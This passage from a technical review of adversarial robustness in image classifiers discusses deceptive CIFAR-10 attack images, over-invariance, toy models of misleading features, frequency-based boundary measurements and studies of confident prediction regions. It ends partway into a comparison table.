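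Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters gave its original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. They included the second condition because confident raters were usually right. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 were invalid. They called 39% of the invalid pictures deceptive, meaning the network and a majority of the raters gave the same wrong answer. In the deceptive examples they printed, the attack had added features of birds, deer or dogs that were absent from the originals. The remaining invalid pictures were ambiguous, with no clear object of any class.

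| Test pictures | Number | What people saw after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 7,371 | Nobody looked |
| Network wrong, picture valid | 1,902 | Usually the labelled object |
| Network wrong, picture ambiguous | about 443 | No clear object |
| Network wrong, picture deceptive | about 284 | The same wrong object as the network |

Removing the 727 invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 out of 9,273). Invalid pictures account for a little over a quarter of its failures. In the other 1,902 failures, at least one rater could still identify the object but the network could not, so oversensitivity is still the larger problem at this bound.

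### A benchmark that rewards the old label

On the deceptive pictures, the network's answer changed in the same way as most of the raters' answers, so the network is not over-invariant there. The fault is in the scoring, which still treats the original label as correct and so gives a higher score to a network that keeps it.

The 284 deceptive pictures amount to 2.8 percentage points of robust accuracy, slightly more than the 2.6 points by which Bartoldson and colleagues' network beat the previous record. In principle, a network could take the lead on this benchmark by being insensitive to changes that people notice. The comparison is only rough, because AutoAttack builds new pictures for every network it tests, and the deceptive ones would differ for another network.

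Training may contain the same error. Bartoldson and colleagues took a picture labelled "horse" and applied the weaker, ten-step attack they used in training. To people, the result could pass for a horse, a dog or something in between, but the training target would still be "horse". They suggested that researchers could remove such pictures from training as well as testing. This preliminary finding rests on one printed example, with no count of how often such cases occur. If they are common, standard training on CIFAR-10 rewards over-invariance, as training on digits does at much larger radii.

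Bartoldson and colleagues used the invalid pictures to explain the predicted ceiling of 90%. They argued that neither people nor networks can give the original label, except by luck, to a picture that no longer shows the object. This is true of people, but a network can keep the original label, as the certified digit network did on 96 of 100 altered digits. Over-invariance could therefore let a network exceed the ceiling. If invalid pictures do limit CIFAR-10 networks to about 90%, those networks must be responding to at least some of the changes that people see.

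### How far the count can be trusted

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would score 90.46% on the full set of attacked pictures, very close to the predicted ceiling for networks. They assumed, without checking, that people would correctly label all 7,371 pictures that the network classified correctly. Any over-invariance would be found in these pictures, because AutoAttack failed to change the network's answer on any of them. If an attack changed what people see in a picture, the network's answer was out of date but was still counted as correct. The study therefore can't measure how over-invariant the network is, although it can show that some of the benchmark's labels are wrong.

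The 90.46% estimate also includes mistakes that the attack didn't cause. If people were right on 64% of the attacked pictures and this was 25% below their accuracy on the unaltered ones, they must have misread more than a tenth of the unaltered ones too. These were difficult pictures, since the network had failed on all of them. The misreadings would explain three or four of the 9.5 points by which the estimate falls short of 100%, leaving about six for the attack. Even after the invalid pictures were removed, the estimate for people was 96.46%. Given this and the spread between the two formulas, the close match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling is weak evidence that the two have the same cause.

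The number of deceptive pictures could be too high if people had already misread some of them in the same way before the attack. The validity rule may also have been too generous, which would make the number too low. Under that rule, a picture counts as valid if one person confidently calls it a horse, even when the other two see a dog. The form had no "cannot tell" option, so people had to guess at ambiguous pictures. Three colleagues who know the dataset and the purpose of the study also do not represent people in general well. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledged that the group was small and put some of the pictures into a public online quiz to add to the estimates.

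*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports a small demonstration with a similar result. Fort was defending a classifier that combines predictions from many layers of a single network. Other researchers had reported breaking it, but a coding error had let their changes build up over 20 rounds to as much as 160/255. Fort repeated the attack within 8/255 on CIFAR-100, and it changed the classifier's answer from house to road in one picture and from sea to mountain in another. When Fort showed both pictures to a lecture audience with a short list of possible classes, most people gave the same new answers as the classifier. Fort concluded that researchers should not automatically count such cases as failures of robustness. But Fort co-invented the classifier, chose both pictures, and gave the audience fewer options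 than the dataset's hundred classes. The demonstration confirms that label changes are possible at 8/255 but does not show how common they are.

### Where the leaderboards stand

Bartoldson and colleagues' network still ranks first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first. The entry with 75.28% under AutoAttack is the same network with an added component, MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. A stronger attack, designed to get useful gradients through MeanSparse, cut that entry's score to 73.10%, so the leaderboard ranks it second.

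On ImageNet, the highest AutoAttack score that Bunzel found is 62.12%, for a network that is 78.80% accurate on unaltered pictures. This network also uses MeanSparse, so a stronger attack might lower its score too. The newest networks on RobustBench date from 2024, and the best public results have hardly changed in the two years since.

### ImageNet at 4/255

Bartoldson and colleagues left the effect of invalid pictures on other benchmarks to later work. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports human trials at the standard perturbation bounds. People could tell that a picture had been altered most of the time at 4/255 and more than 80% of the time at 8/255. But people can notice that a photograph of a cat looks odd and still see a cat, in which case the label is still correct.

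The ImageNet experiments in which people did change their answers used perturbations much larger than the standard bound of 4/255 per value. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) found that about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category after changes of l2 size 30. Moving every value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by the full 4/255 produces an l2 change of only about 6. The cat that turned into a shower curtain also needed four times the standard bound.

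Whether a perturbation changes people's answers also depends on how broad the classes are. Gaziv and colleagues sorted pictures into nine broad categories such as dog, bird and fish, so an answer changed only when the animal became a very different one. The full ImageNet benchmark has 118 classes for dogs alone. Turning one breed into a similar one may take a much smaller change than turning a dog into a fish, and 4/255 might sometimes be enough. Testing this would require raters who can tell the breeds apart, which most people can't do.

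## Why does training inside a small ball produce invariance outside it?

Adversarial training sets no target outside its epsilon ball, yet robust digit classifiers kept the original label on images changed well beyond it, which people read as a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues found this effect even with a small training radius. Networks robust only to changes below 0.1 misclassified these images more often than an undefended network did, although the images had been changed by 0.3 or more.

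Researchers have proposed three explanations. The first is that datasets contain features that predict the label but are harder to change than the object itself, and that robust training favours them. The second comes from experiments on decision boundaries, in which slightly shifting the training pictures made a network ignore features that the attack had hardly touched. The third, from linear algebra, is that a network can't become less sensitive in one direction without becoming less sensitive in others. The first explains why the fault doesn't lower test accuracy. The second has the most direct evidence of changes outside the ball, but the experiments involve no human labels. The third is the weakest because it depends on a property that training need not preserve.

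### Features that are harder to change than the object

Although an over-invariant network gives wrong answers, it can score well, but only if it fits the training images and generalizes to new ones.

To fit the training pictures robustly, a network must give one label to the whole ball around each one. It can do this as long as balls around pictures with different labels don't overlap, and on MNIST they rarely overlap. Two different digits nearly always have a pixel that is black in one and white in the other, so they are about 1 apart in the l-infinity norm, and two balls of radius 0.4 cover only 0.8 of that distance. The redrawn digits contain grey strokes, and MNIST has hardly any such pictures, so training rarely penalises the network for mislabelling them. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large MNIST might contain no such pictures, because its digits are all centred,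 straightened and almost purely black and white.

The fault also carries over to new pictures, which is harder to explain. The certified network had not trained on any of the test digits, yet its guarantee covered most of them, so it can't simply have memorised its training set. It must use overly-robust features, which identify new digits but stay the same when an image changes enough for people to label it differently.

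One example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. This number predicts the class 8 fairly well in MNIST, but it is presumably a poor guide in handwriting generally, since it also depends on the pen and the size of the writing. Like rounding pixels at 0.5, it withstands pixel changes of up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues offered this as an illustration and did not show that any network counts pixels.

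### A toy dataset with a misleading feature

To show how a dataset can acquire such a feature, Tramèr and colleagues constructed a toy task. Each input has d + 2 numbers, all of which depend on a hidden coin flip z, equal to +1 or −1:

- The first number is x1 = z/2. Its sign defines the true label, the one people would give.
- The second is x2 = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and x2 = −z otherwise.
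- The other d numbers are random, with mean z/√d and variance k.

The constant k sets how varied the inputs are, and in the wider world it is large. At k = 100, the second number matches the true label with probability (1 + 0.01)/2, or 50.5% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. People who assemble a dataset tend to leave out unusual examples, and the toy task models this cleaning by lowering k to 1 + α, where α is small. With α = 0.02, the second number matches the label with probability (1 + 1/1.02)/2, or about 99% of the time.

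For an input with x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 1, an attacker who can change each number by up to 0.99 can lower x2 only to 0.01. Its sign stays the same, so a classifier that uses only x2 gives the same answer. But lowering x1 by 0.51, to −0.01, flips the true label. The classifier's answer therefore stays the same under changes almost twice as large as the one needed to change the true label.

Robust accuracy on the cleaned dataset looks like this for two simple classifiers, one for each feature:

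| Largest change allowed | Uses only the first feature | Uses only the second feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 0% | 99% |

The classifier that uses the first feature is right about every input, because that feature defines the true label. At a limit of 0.6 it nevertheless scores zero, because it follows the true label when the attacker changes it and the benchmark does not. (The table leaves out a small share of wrong labels that the toy dataset also contains. If 1% of the labels were wrong, each non-zero figure would fall by about a point.)

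Ordinary test accuracy can't reveal the fault either, because the test inputs come from the same cleaned source as the training inputs, so the two features disagree on only one input in a hundred. In the wider world the second classifier would be right 50.5% of the time. To find this out, a researcher needs new human labels for inputs that the cleaning left out or for inputs altered on purpose.

The remaining d numbers represent the opposite fault, oversensitivity. Each is a faint clue to the label, but in the cleaned dataset the sign of their sum matches the label about 84% of the time. If d is 10,000, an attacker can reverse the whole group by moving each number by 0.02. The label depends on the input only through the first number, so a classifier that uses that number alone is as accurate as possible, and it withstands any change below 0.5. So the task as Tramèr and colleagues define it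 doesn't support their claim that the most accurate classifier relies partly on the faint clues and is therefore fragile. The result about invariance does not depend on this claim.

They also tested whether making the dataset less tidy reduces over-invariance, as it should if robust networks rely on accidental regularities in tidy data. They trained digit classifiers against an attacker who slightly rotated and shifted each digit before adding noise. As the radius grew, high robust accuracy became harder to reach, and these networks agreed with people on the redrawn digits more often than networks trained without the rotations and shifts. At large radii, though, they still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. Accidental regularities therefore seem to cause part of the over-invariance on digits, though perhaps not all of it.

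### From large radii to small ones

The proof shows that an overly-robust classifier exists, but not that training will find it. When the radius is above 0.5, training for robust accuracy favors this classifier because the true feature has a robust accuracy of zero. Below 0.5, the true feature's robust accuracy is one point higher than the overly-robust classifier's, so robust accuracy alone can't explain why networks trained at small radii were over-invariant.

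The training loss may fill this gap, because it also rewards confidence. An attacker with a limit of ε can reduce each feature by ε. Without an attack, the first feature is 0.5 and the second is 1, twice as large. An attack of size 0.4 reduces them to 0.1 and 0.6, which makes the second six times as large. For a classifier trained to be confident under attack, the second feature therefore becomes more useful relative to the first as ε grows, well before ε reaches the label-change distance.

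Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed a similar effect in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Core features determine the answer, while spurious features are only correlated with them. They proved that the average squared error under the worst attack of size ε is

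L(θ) = c2σ² + (c1σ + ε‖θ‖q)²

Here θ is the weight vector, σ² is the ordinary mean squared error, and c1 ≈ 0.80 and c2 ≈ 0.36 are constants. The attack adds a penalty on the size of the weights. If the attacker's limit is in the l-p norm, the penalty uses the l-q norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. An l2 attack therefore adds an l2 penalty, and an l-infinity attack adds an l1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

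Suppose a spurious feature is nearly a copy of a core feature that has a weight of 1. Moving half the weight to the spurious feature hardly changes the predictions. Under an l2 attack, the move lowers the penalty ‖θ‖₂ from 1 to √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, so training favors using the spurious feature. Under an l-infinity attack, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, which stays at 1, so the move has no benefit. But if the spurious feature's values are three times as large, a weight of 1/3 on it can replace the weight of 1 on the core feature, which cuts the l-infinity penalty to a third.

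Moayeri and colleagues found this pattern in numerical experiments. Reliance on spurious features grew with ε under l1 and l2 attacks, but under l-infinity attacks it grew only when the spurious features had the larger scale. The toy task meets that condition because its misleading feature is twice the size of the true one.

On five image benchmarks, twenty adversarially trained networks relied on backgrounds more than ordinarily trained ones did, and the effect was stronger after l2 training than after l-infinity training. A network that recognises a seabird partly by the sea may keep its answer when a land bird replaces the seabird, which would be over-invariance. But the benchmarks measured reliance on backgrounds in general, not whether the networks kept a label after a small change that made people drop it.

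Robust training does not always favour the wrong feature. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) found that l-infinity perturbations can reduce a linear classifier's reliance on a spurious feature if that feature is only moderately correlated with the label. When the correlation was very strong, the benefit remained only if the core feature was easy to learn. The evidence comes from theory and synthetic data, so it is unclear which case applies to real photographs.

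### Measuring the boundary one frequency at a time

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, examined the boundaries of trained networks directly. They measured margins while allowing only certain kinds of change. For a set of directions S, the margin of a picture x is

min ‖δ‖2 such that δ lies in S and F(x + δ) ≠ F(x)

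where F is the network's prediction. A large margin means that the network tolerates a large change of that kind. They estimated it with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and restricted the search to S.

They chose the directions using the discrete cosine transform, which expresses a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns vary slowly across the picture, as in a gradual shift from light to dark, while high-frequency patterns alternate from one pixel to the next and make up the finest detail. They measured the margins of test pictures within small groups of these patterns, from the lowest frequencies to the highest.

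Researchers first used artificial data to check whether a network ignores directions that carry no information. The data had 100 dimensions, and the two classes differed along only one of them. After training, the median margin was 2.5 along that direction and 102 when restricted to three random directions at right angles to it. The network had placed its boundary across the useful direction and was nearly constant along the others.

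In ordinary networks for MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10 they were more even, which suggests those networks also use fine detail. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues linked these patterns to the training data in two experiments. In the first, they swapped the low and high frequencies in every picture and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet the margins roughly swapped too, so the design of the network can't be the whole cause. In the second, they removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training pictures. The resulting network was nearly invariant to high-frequency changes, and its accuracy on ordinary test pictures was 89.7%, compared with 93.0% for a network trained on the full pictures.

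Further training can also remove existing boundaries. The researchers trained a network on a mixture of low-frequency and high-frequency versions of CIFAR-10, and it classified 57% of the high-frequency test pictures correctly. After further training on the low-frequency pictures alone, this fell to 10%, which is chance for ten classes. The network lost its high-frequency boundaries even though they had not reduced its accuracy on the low-frequency pictures. Adding the high-frequency pictures back to the training set raised accuracy on them to 59%.

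Ordinary training therefore already pushes networks towards invariance wherever the data do not require a boundary. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) had earlier found that ordinary networks are over-invariant. They attributed this partly to the standard cross-entropy loss, which does not encourage a network to consider every feature that matters for the task.

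### Small shifts with distant effects

Adversarial training widened the margins on all three datasets, with the largest increase at high frequencies. This is surprising because the training objective did not require wider margins there. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations used in training were concentrated at low frequencies and had hardly any high-frequency content. On ImageNet, the ordinary network's high-frequency margin was already much larger than the training perturbations.

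Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute this invariance to features disappearing from the training data. An attack moves each training image slightly, which can make a feature too unreliable to use. The network then drops the feature, and the boundary that depended on it disappears or moves far away, by a distance that does not depend on the size of the attack.

They showed how abrupt this can be with a second artificial dataset. A network could separate the two classes either by a small gap in one direction or by alternating stripes, 10 units apart, in another. When the parameter that sets the gap's size was below 0.2, the network used the stripes and was almost invariant to changes across the gap. Above 0.5, it used the gap instead. Moving the training points by a fraction of a unit in one direction therefore removed the network's boundaries in another. Test accuracy was 100% in both cases,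 and different random starting points gave the same result. The researchers suspect that training tends to connect examples of the same class by straight paths when it can, but they left open whether other tendencies can also cause such a switch.

Training on a few altered pictures is enough to move the decision boundary around them. The researchers took a CIFAR-10 network with 90% accuracy and picked 100 of the 50,000 training pictures at random. They replaced each with an altered version that the network misclassified, kept the original label, and trained the network a little further. The boundary moved much further away from those 100 pictures in the direction of the alteration. It moved far less around 1,000 pictures that they had not altered, and test accuracy was still 90%.

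These experiments show that training inside a small ball can create invariance far outside it, but not that the network ignores changes people notice. Some of the high-frequency detail that networks use is invisible to people, so a network that stops using it may become more like a human viewer. The frequency measurements also do not isolate changes to whole strokes, such as those made by redrawing a digit.

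The extra invariance can also be useful. In *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, Modas (2022) trained networks to judge from a photograph how full a cup or glass was, then tested them on containers absent from the training pictures. Starting from an adversarially trained ImageNet network instead of an ordinary one raised accuracy from 65.6% to 73.3% on one of three splits of the containers into training and test sets, and by about three and six points on the other two. These gains are probably a little too high, because Modas chose the training radius by comparing results on the same test pictures.

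In their review, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues combined the boundary experiments with the idea of overly-robust features. Training makes a network ignore information it does not need, and small shifts in the training pictures can change what it ignores. Adversarial training could therefore leave a network relying on features that survive the attack but mean little to people. This would explain both why the invariance extends beyond the ball and why it can conflict with human labels. It is the most plausible account so far, but the link between the boundary experiments and overly-robust features is still a conjecture, and they call for more research. A direct test would measure margins, before and after adversarial training, along changes that make people see a different object.

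### The argument from linear maps

*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan et al., 2023) gives a more abstract reason to expect a trade-off. Its example is a model f(x) = Ax, where A is an invertible square matrix. Such a model never gives two different inputs the same output, but the two outputs can be very close.

Every matrix of this kind has a set of perpendicular input directions, each with a stretch factor called a singular value. If the singular value is σ, a change of size 1 in that direction moves the output by σ. An attacker would choose the direction with the largest singular value, σmax. Someone looking for a large change that the model barely registers would choose the one with the smallest, σmin. The ratio between them is the condition number:

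κ = σmax / σmin

Suppose σmax is 100 and σmin is 1. A change of size 1 in the most sensitive direction moves the output by 100, which is the linear counterpart of an adversarial example. Dividing the matrix by 100 removes this sensitivity, since σmax is now 1. But σmin is now 0.01, so a change of size 100 in the least sensitive direction moves the output by only 1. As long as κ stays large, the model must be very sensitive in some direction or very insensitive in another.

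The argument works only if κ stays fixed, and adversarial training does not require that. Training could bring the largest singular value down from 100 to 1 and leave the smallest at 1. All the singular values would then equal 1, so the model would respond equally to changes in every direction and have neither fault.

A further problem is that dividing all of a classifier's scores by 100 changes none of its predictions, so every attack that worked before still works, and no margin grows. A linear classifier becomes more robust only if training changes how it responds to some directions relative to others, and then there is no reason to expect κ to stay at 100. Balasubramanian and colleagues proposed the argument for tasks such as regression, where the exact output matters, not for classification.

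A classifier score that is a linear function of d inputs stays constant along d − 1 perpendicular directions. For a CIFAR-10 picture, 3,071 of 3,072 directions have no effect on the score. Even with ten scores, one for each class, at least 3,062 directions affect none of them. Many common networks are linear within small regions of image space, so the same count applies within each region. This allows for considerable over-invariance, but the count is the same for ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so it can't explain a difference between them.

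Real networks do not all behave as a general trade-off would predict. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. After adversarial training, a ResNet-50 kept its confidence over larger regions, but DeiT-S, which has a different design, became less invariant by several measures.

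## How far do regions of unchanged prediction extend?

The boundary experiments measured how much an image must change before a network's prediction changes. Other researchers have studied which images lie in the region where the prediction stays the same, and whether adversarial training enlarges that region. Their results seem to conflict. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained network stayed confident over more of the space between photographs than an ordinary network of the same design. On CIFAR-10, more robust networks seem to have confident regions with fewer dimensions. Most of the conflict comes from differences in where each group started its search and how much confidence it required.

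### Swapping the picture and keeping the output

An ordinary network discards information as it goes, so it is hard to find all the pictures that produce a given output. In their 2018 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues avoided this problem by using an invertible network, in which every step has an exact inverse. Such a network has as many outputs as inputs. For a CIFAR-10 picture that would mean 3,072 outputs, ten of which could serve as the logits. The decision depends only on the logits. The other 3,062 outputs, called nuisance variables, hold the rest of the information in the picture.

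If F(x) = (s, n), where s stands for the logits and n for the nuisance variables, two pictures A and B can exchange parts as follows:

1. Run both pictures through the network to get (sA, nA) and (sB, nB).
2. Combine the logits of A with the nuisance variables of B.
3. Run the network backwards to get a new picture, x* = F⁻¹(sA, nB).

Because the inverse is exact, x* has the same logits as A and therefore the same probability for every class. In the experiment, however, x* looked like B. If the logits captured what people use to tell objects apart, it should have shown the object from A. On ImageNet, the researchers could combine the appearance of almost any picture with any set of 1,000 class probabilities. The network classified about as well as a standard ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. It had no adversarial training, so this kind of over-invariance can occur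 without it.

On MNIST, a separate classifier that used only the nuisance variables misclassified 0.34% of test digits, slightly fewer than the 0.39% that the network misclassified using its logits. The network's decision therefore ignored variables that were enough to identify nearly every digit, which is why Jacobsen and colleagues proposed a modified training loss.

They also tested an ordinary ResNet-152, which has no exact inverse. They adjusted the pixels of picture B by gradient descent for 3,000 steps, until its logits closely matched those of picture A. The result still looked like B.

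This last experiment is also a standard adversarial attack. The new picture is a sensitivity adversarial example relative to B, whose object it still shows, and an invariance adversarial example relative to A, whose label it shares. Jacobsen and colleagues pointed out that if the size of the change isn't limited, the two faults differ only in the choice of reference picture. A picture that looks like B and gets A's label therefore doesn't show whether the network is ignoring real differences between the objects or reacting to faint marks on B.

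### Walking from a goose to a dog

Balasubramanian and colleagues developed a method that works on ordinary networks because it needs only their gradients. They called it Level Set Traversal. It starts from a source picture, such as a goose, and alters it step by step towards a target picture, such as a Scottish terrier, while keeping the network confident that it shows a goose. The walk stays inside a superlevel set, which contains every picture to which the network gives class j with probability at least p:

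L⁺(p, j) = { x : f_j(x) ≥ p }

Each round of the algorithm has five steps:

1. Compute the difference between the target and the current picture, Δ = x_target − x.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss for the source class. This is the direction in which confidence in "goose" falls fastest.
3. Remove the part of Δ that lies along g, and move 1% of the way along what remains: x + 0.01 × (Δ − (g·Δ / ‖g‖²) g).
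4. Take a small step against the gradient, changing each value by at most 0.002, to win back any lost confidence.
5. Stop if confidence has fallen more than 0.2 below its value for the source picture. Otherwise start another round, up to 400 in all.

The third step works because a tiny change at right angles to the gradient barely changes confidence. The gradient keeps changing direction, so small losses of confidence would add up over many iterations. The fourth step corrects for this. Without the correction, the walks ended much further from their targets.

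The gradient is only one of about 150,000 directions, so avoiding it barely restricts the algorithm's movement. If the algorithm removed nothing from Δ, steps of 1% would leave 37% of the original distance after 100 rounds, 13% after 200 and 2% after 400. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the typical difference per value was 0.141 after 100 rounds, 0.052 after 200 and 0.008 after 400. The difference shrank almost as fast as it would on a direct path to the target, so keeping the prediction at "goose" hardly slowed the algorithm.

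The final picture looks like the terrier, but the network still classifies it as a goose with high confidence. The same happened for every pairing of five test pictures, which also included a meerkat, an academic gown and a cleaver.

### Straight paths and a star shape

The walk can curve, but Balasubramanian and colleagues found that confidence in the source class usually also stays high along a straight line from the source to the final picture. Each point on this line is a blend of the two pictures. For the ordinary ResNet-50, average confidence in the source class was 0.99 on the source pictures and 0.96 along the lines. Confidence dropped quickly if the line continued even slightly past the final picture.

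A set is star-like if it has a central point from which the straight line to every other point stays inside the set. Here the goose photograph is the centre, and one arm extends towards each target. The researchers suggested that there may be as many arms as there are pictures in all the other classes, extrapolating from about 1,000 source pictures with five targets each. They showed that the region contains a star-like part, but not that the whole region is star-like.

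Many pictures that share a label have no such line between them. When the same researchers used a standard attack to give a picture another class's label, confidence in that class fell almost to zero on the way to a genuine picture of it. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) used GoogLeNet, an older ImageNet network, to measure the lowest confidence between 5,000 pairs of genuine photographs of the same class and 5,000 pairs of one genuine and one attacked photograph. The median was about 17% for the genuine pairs and about 0.25% for the pairs with an attacked photograph.

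Vrabel and colleagues avoided the dips in every case they tried by bending the line at one or more points. They even found such a path, made of four straight pieces, between two synthetic pictures in an untrained network with random weights. They suspect that connected regions are largely a consequence of high-dimensional geometry. If they are right, finding a goose and a terrier-like picture in one connected region is weak evidence about what the network has learned. The straight arms are more distinctive, but Balasubramanian and colleagues attributed them partly to the search method, which smooths the corrections in its fourth step.

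### What adversarial training changed

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested whether adversarial training enlarges regions of unchanged prediction by comparing ordinary ImageNet networks with ones adversarially trained at a perturbation size of 4/255. They used two architectures, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer DeiT-S.

They used LPIPS, a distance based on another network's internal activations, to measure how close each final picture came to its target. An LPIPS of 0 means no difference. They also took triangles whose corners are the source picture and two final pictures, so that each point inside is a blend of all three. For each triangle, they averaged the classifier's confidence in the source class over 66 evenly spaced blends.

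| | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | DeiT-S, ordinary | DeiT-S, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from final picture to target (LPIPS) | 0.002 | 0.057 | 0.024 | 0.219 |
| Largest difference from target in any one value | 0.046 | 0.746 | 0.116 | 0.821 |
| Confidence on the source picture | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Average confidence along the lines | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
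| Average confidence over the triangles | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's average confidence over the triangles from 0.56 to 0.83, even though it lowered confidence on the source pictures. By this measure, the adversarially trained network is more invariant over distances far beyond its training radius.

The robust network's final pictures, however, differ more from their targets than the ordinary network's do, and they sometimes show traces of the source. The ordinary network's final picture is a terrier with a faint perturbation, so it is also a sensitivity adversarial example of the terrier, and adversarial training makes such examples harder to find. The robust network's "goose" region therefore fills more of the space between photographs but stops further from the terrier.

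The gap between 0.56 and 0.83 also overstates the change, because confidence tends to be higher when a triangle's corners are closer to the source, and the robust network's walks stopped earlier. When the researchers stopped the ordinary network's walks after 200 rounds, its final pictures were about as far from their targets (LPIPS 0.064) as the robust network's, and its average confidence over the triangles was 0.70. In this fairer comparison, the increase to 0.83 is about half as large.

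DeiT-S shows no clear increase. After adversarial training, its average confidence fell from 0.68 to 0.59 over the triangles and from 0.94 to 0.73 along the lines. Part of the drop reflects lower confidence everywhere. As a share of confidence on the source picture, the triangle average hardly changed, from 80% to 78%. The two robust networks came from different research groups that used different training methods, so the contrast with ResNet-50 may not be due to the design alone.

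The CIFAR-10 results are mixed as well. An ordinary network had an average confidence of 0.86 over the triangles, and three adversarially trained ones averaged between 0.79 and 0.89. But the robust networks had only 0.63 to 0.75 confidence on the source photographs, so they were more confident about the blends than about the originals. In all three, confidence was no more than 0.1 below its value on the source photograph across more than 99% of each triangle, compared with 81% for the ordinary network. One of the three was trained with HAT, the method meant to curb excessive margins, and it did no better on this measure than the other two.

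No humans labelled these blends. "Goose" is a reasonable answer for one that is mostly goose, but an equal mixture of goose, terrier and cleaver may not look like any recognizable object. The triangles therefore show how far a network's confidence extends, but not how much of it is misplaced.

### Counting the dimensions of a confident region

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure the whole region that a network assigns to a class. They defined the network's perceptual manifold for class c as every possible picture that it gives to that class with more than 90% confidence:

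PM = { x in [0,1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

A picture is a point in D dimensions, where D is the number of values in the picture. The region is a superlevel set, which contains every picture to which the classifier gives a chosen class a probability of at least 0.9. Each sample from this set started as random noise, and gradient ascent raised the probability of the class until it reached 0.9. Up to a million samples were collected this way.

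They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupy. Any collection of pictures has a set of perpendicular directions along which it varies independently, with variances λ1, λ2 and so on. The participation ratio is

(λ1 + λ2 + … + λD)² / (λ1² + λ2² + … + λD²)

If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. If three directions have variances of 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18 = 2, because one direction accounts for most of the variation.

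The participation ratio, an estimate of dimension, was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network (94.8% accuracy, no robustness) assigned to a class, and about 10 for the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class. A second estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, was at least 500 for the network's images and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, at a confidence level of 0.8, the images that an ordinary ResNet-50 assigned to a class had more than 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Since volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, the researchers concluded that networks assign exponentially more images to a class than people do.

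The participation ratio of 3,060 may reflect the starting noise more than the region the network classifies as "cat". Random noise varies equally in every direction, so its participation ratio is 3,072, or about 3,063 when estimated from a million samples. An ordinary network becomes confident after a very small change, so the resulting images are still almost entirely noise. The high ratio is good evidence that nearly every noise image is close to one the network confidently classifies as "cat". It is much weaker evidence about the shape of the region further in, because the search stops at the edge.

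A control experiment with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, is consistent with this interpretation. Salvatore and colleagues searched for pictures that matched "a photo of a bedroom" and for pictures that matched a meaningless string of letters. The participation ratio was above 135,000 in both cases, with no detectable difference between them.

### The test on eighteen networks

Salvatore and colleagues proposed that high dimension causes adversarial vulnerability, because a region that fills almost all of image space must lie close to every picture. They illustrated this with a simple model. Two random points in the unit cube have an average squared difference of 1/6 in each coordinate. If a region spreads widely in d of the D dimensions and is flat in the rest, one can choose a point in it that removes the difference in those d dimensions. What remains is

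expected squared distance ≈ (D − d) / 6

With D = 3,072, this gives about 509 for a 20-dimensional region and 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. The full model adds a term for the region's limited width, and in their simulation the distance fell from about 500 to about 50.

This led to the predictions that more robust networks should have regions with fewer dimensions, and that those regions should be further from a random picture. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The average participation ratio fell to about 250 for the most robust networks. The squared distance from the starting noise rose from near zero to about 600, more than the 512 between two random noise pictures. Tests on ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

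The decline is uneven. A network with 43% robust accuracy still had participation ratios ranging from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and its samples looked like noise. A network with 71% robust accuracy had ratios of 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and samples from those three classes were recognisable. But even in the most robust networks, the main directions of variation overlapped with those of real photographs only slightly more than expected by chance.

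The correlation does not establish that lower dimension makes a network robust, since robustness could just as well lower the measured dimension. If a network becomes confident only after a large change, the search has to overwrite most of the noise, and the results may resemble one another. The sampling procedure also varied, because the search needed added noise or momentum to succeed on some of the more robust networks. The search failed altogether for two combinations of network and class, including horses on the record-holding network of Bartoldson and colleagues.

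### Leaving a region and entering it

The two lines of research measured different things, as a comparison of their methods shows.

| | Level Set Traversal | Perceptual manifold |
|---|---|---|
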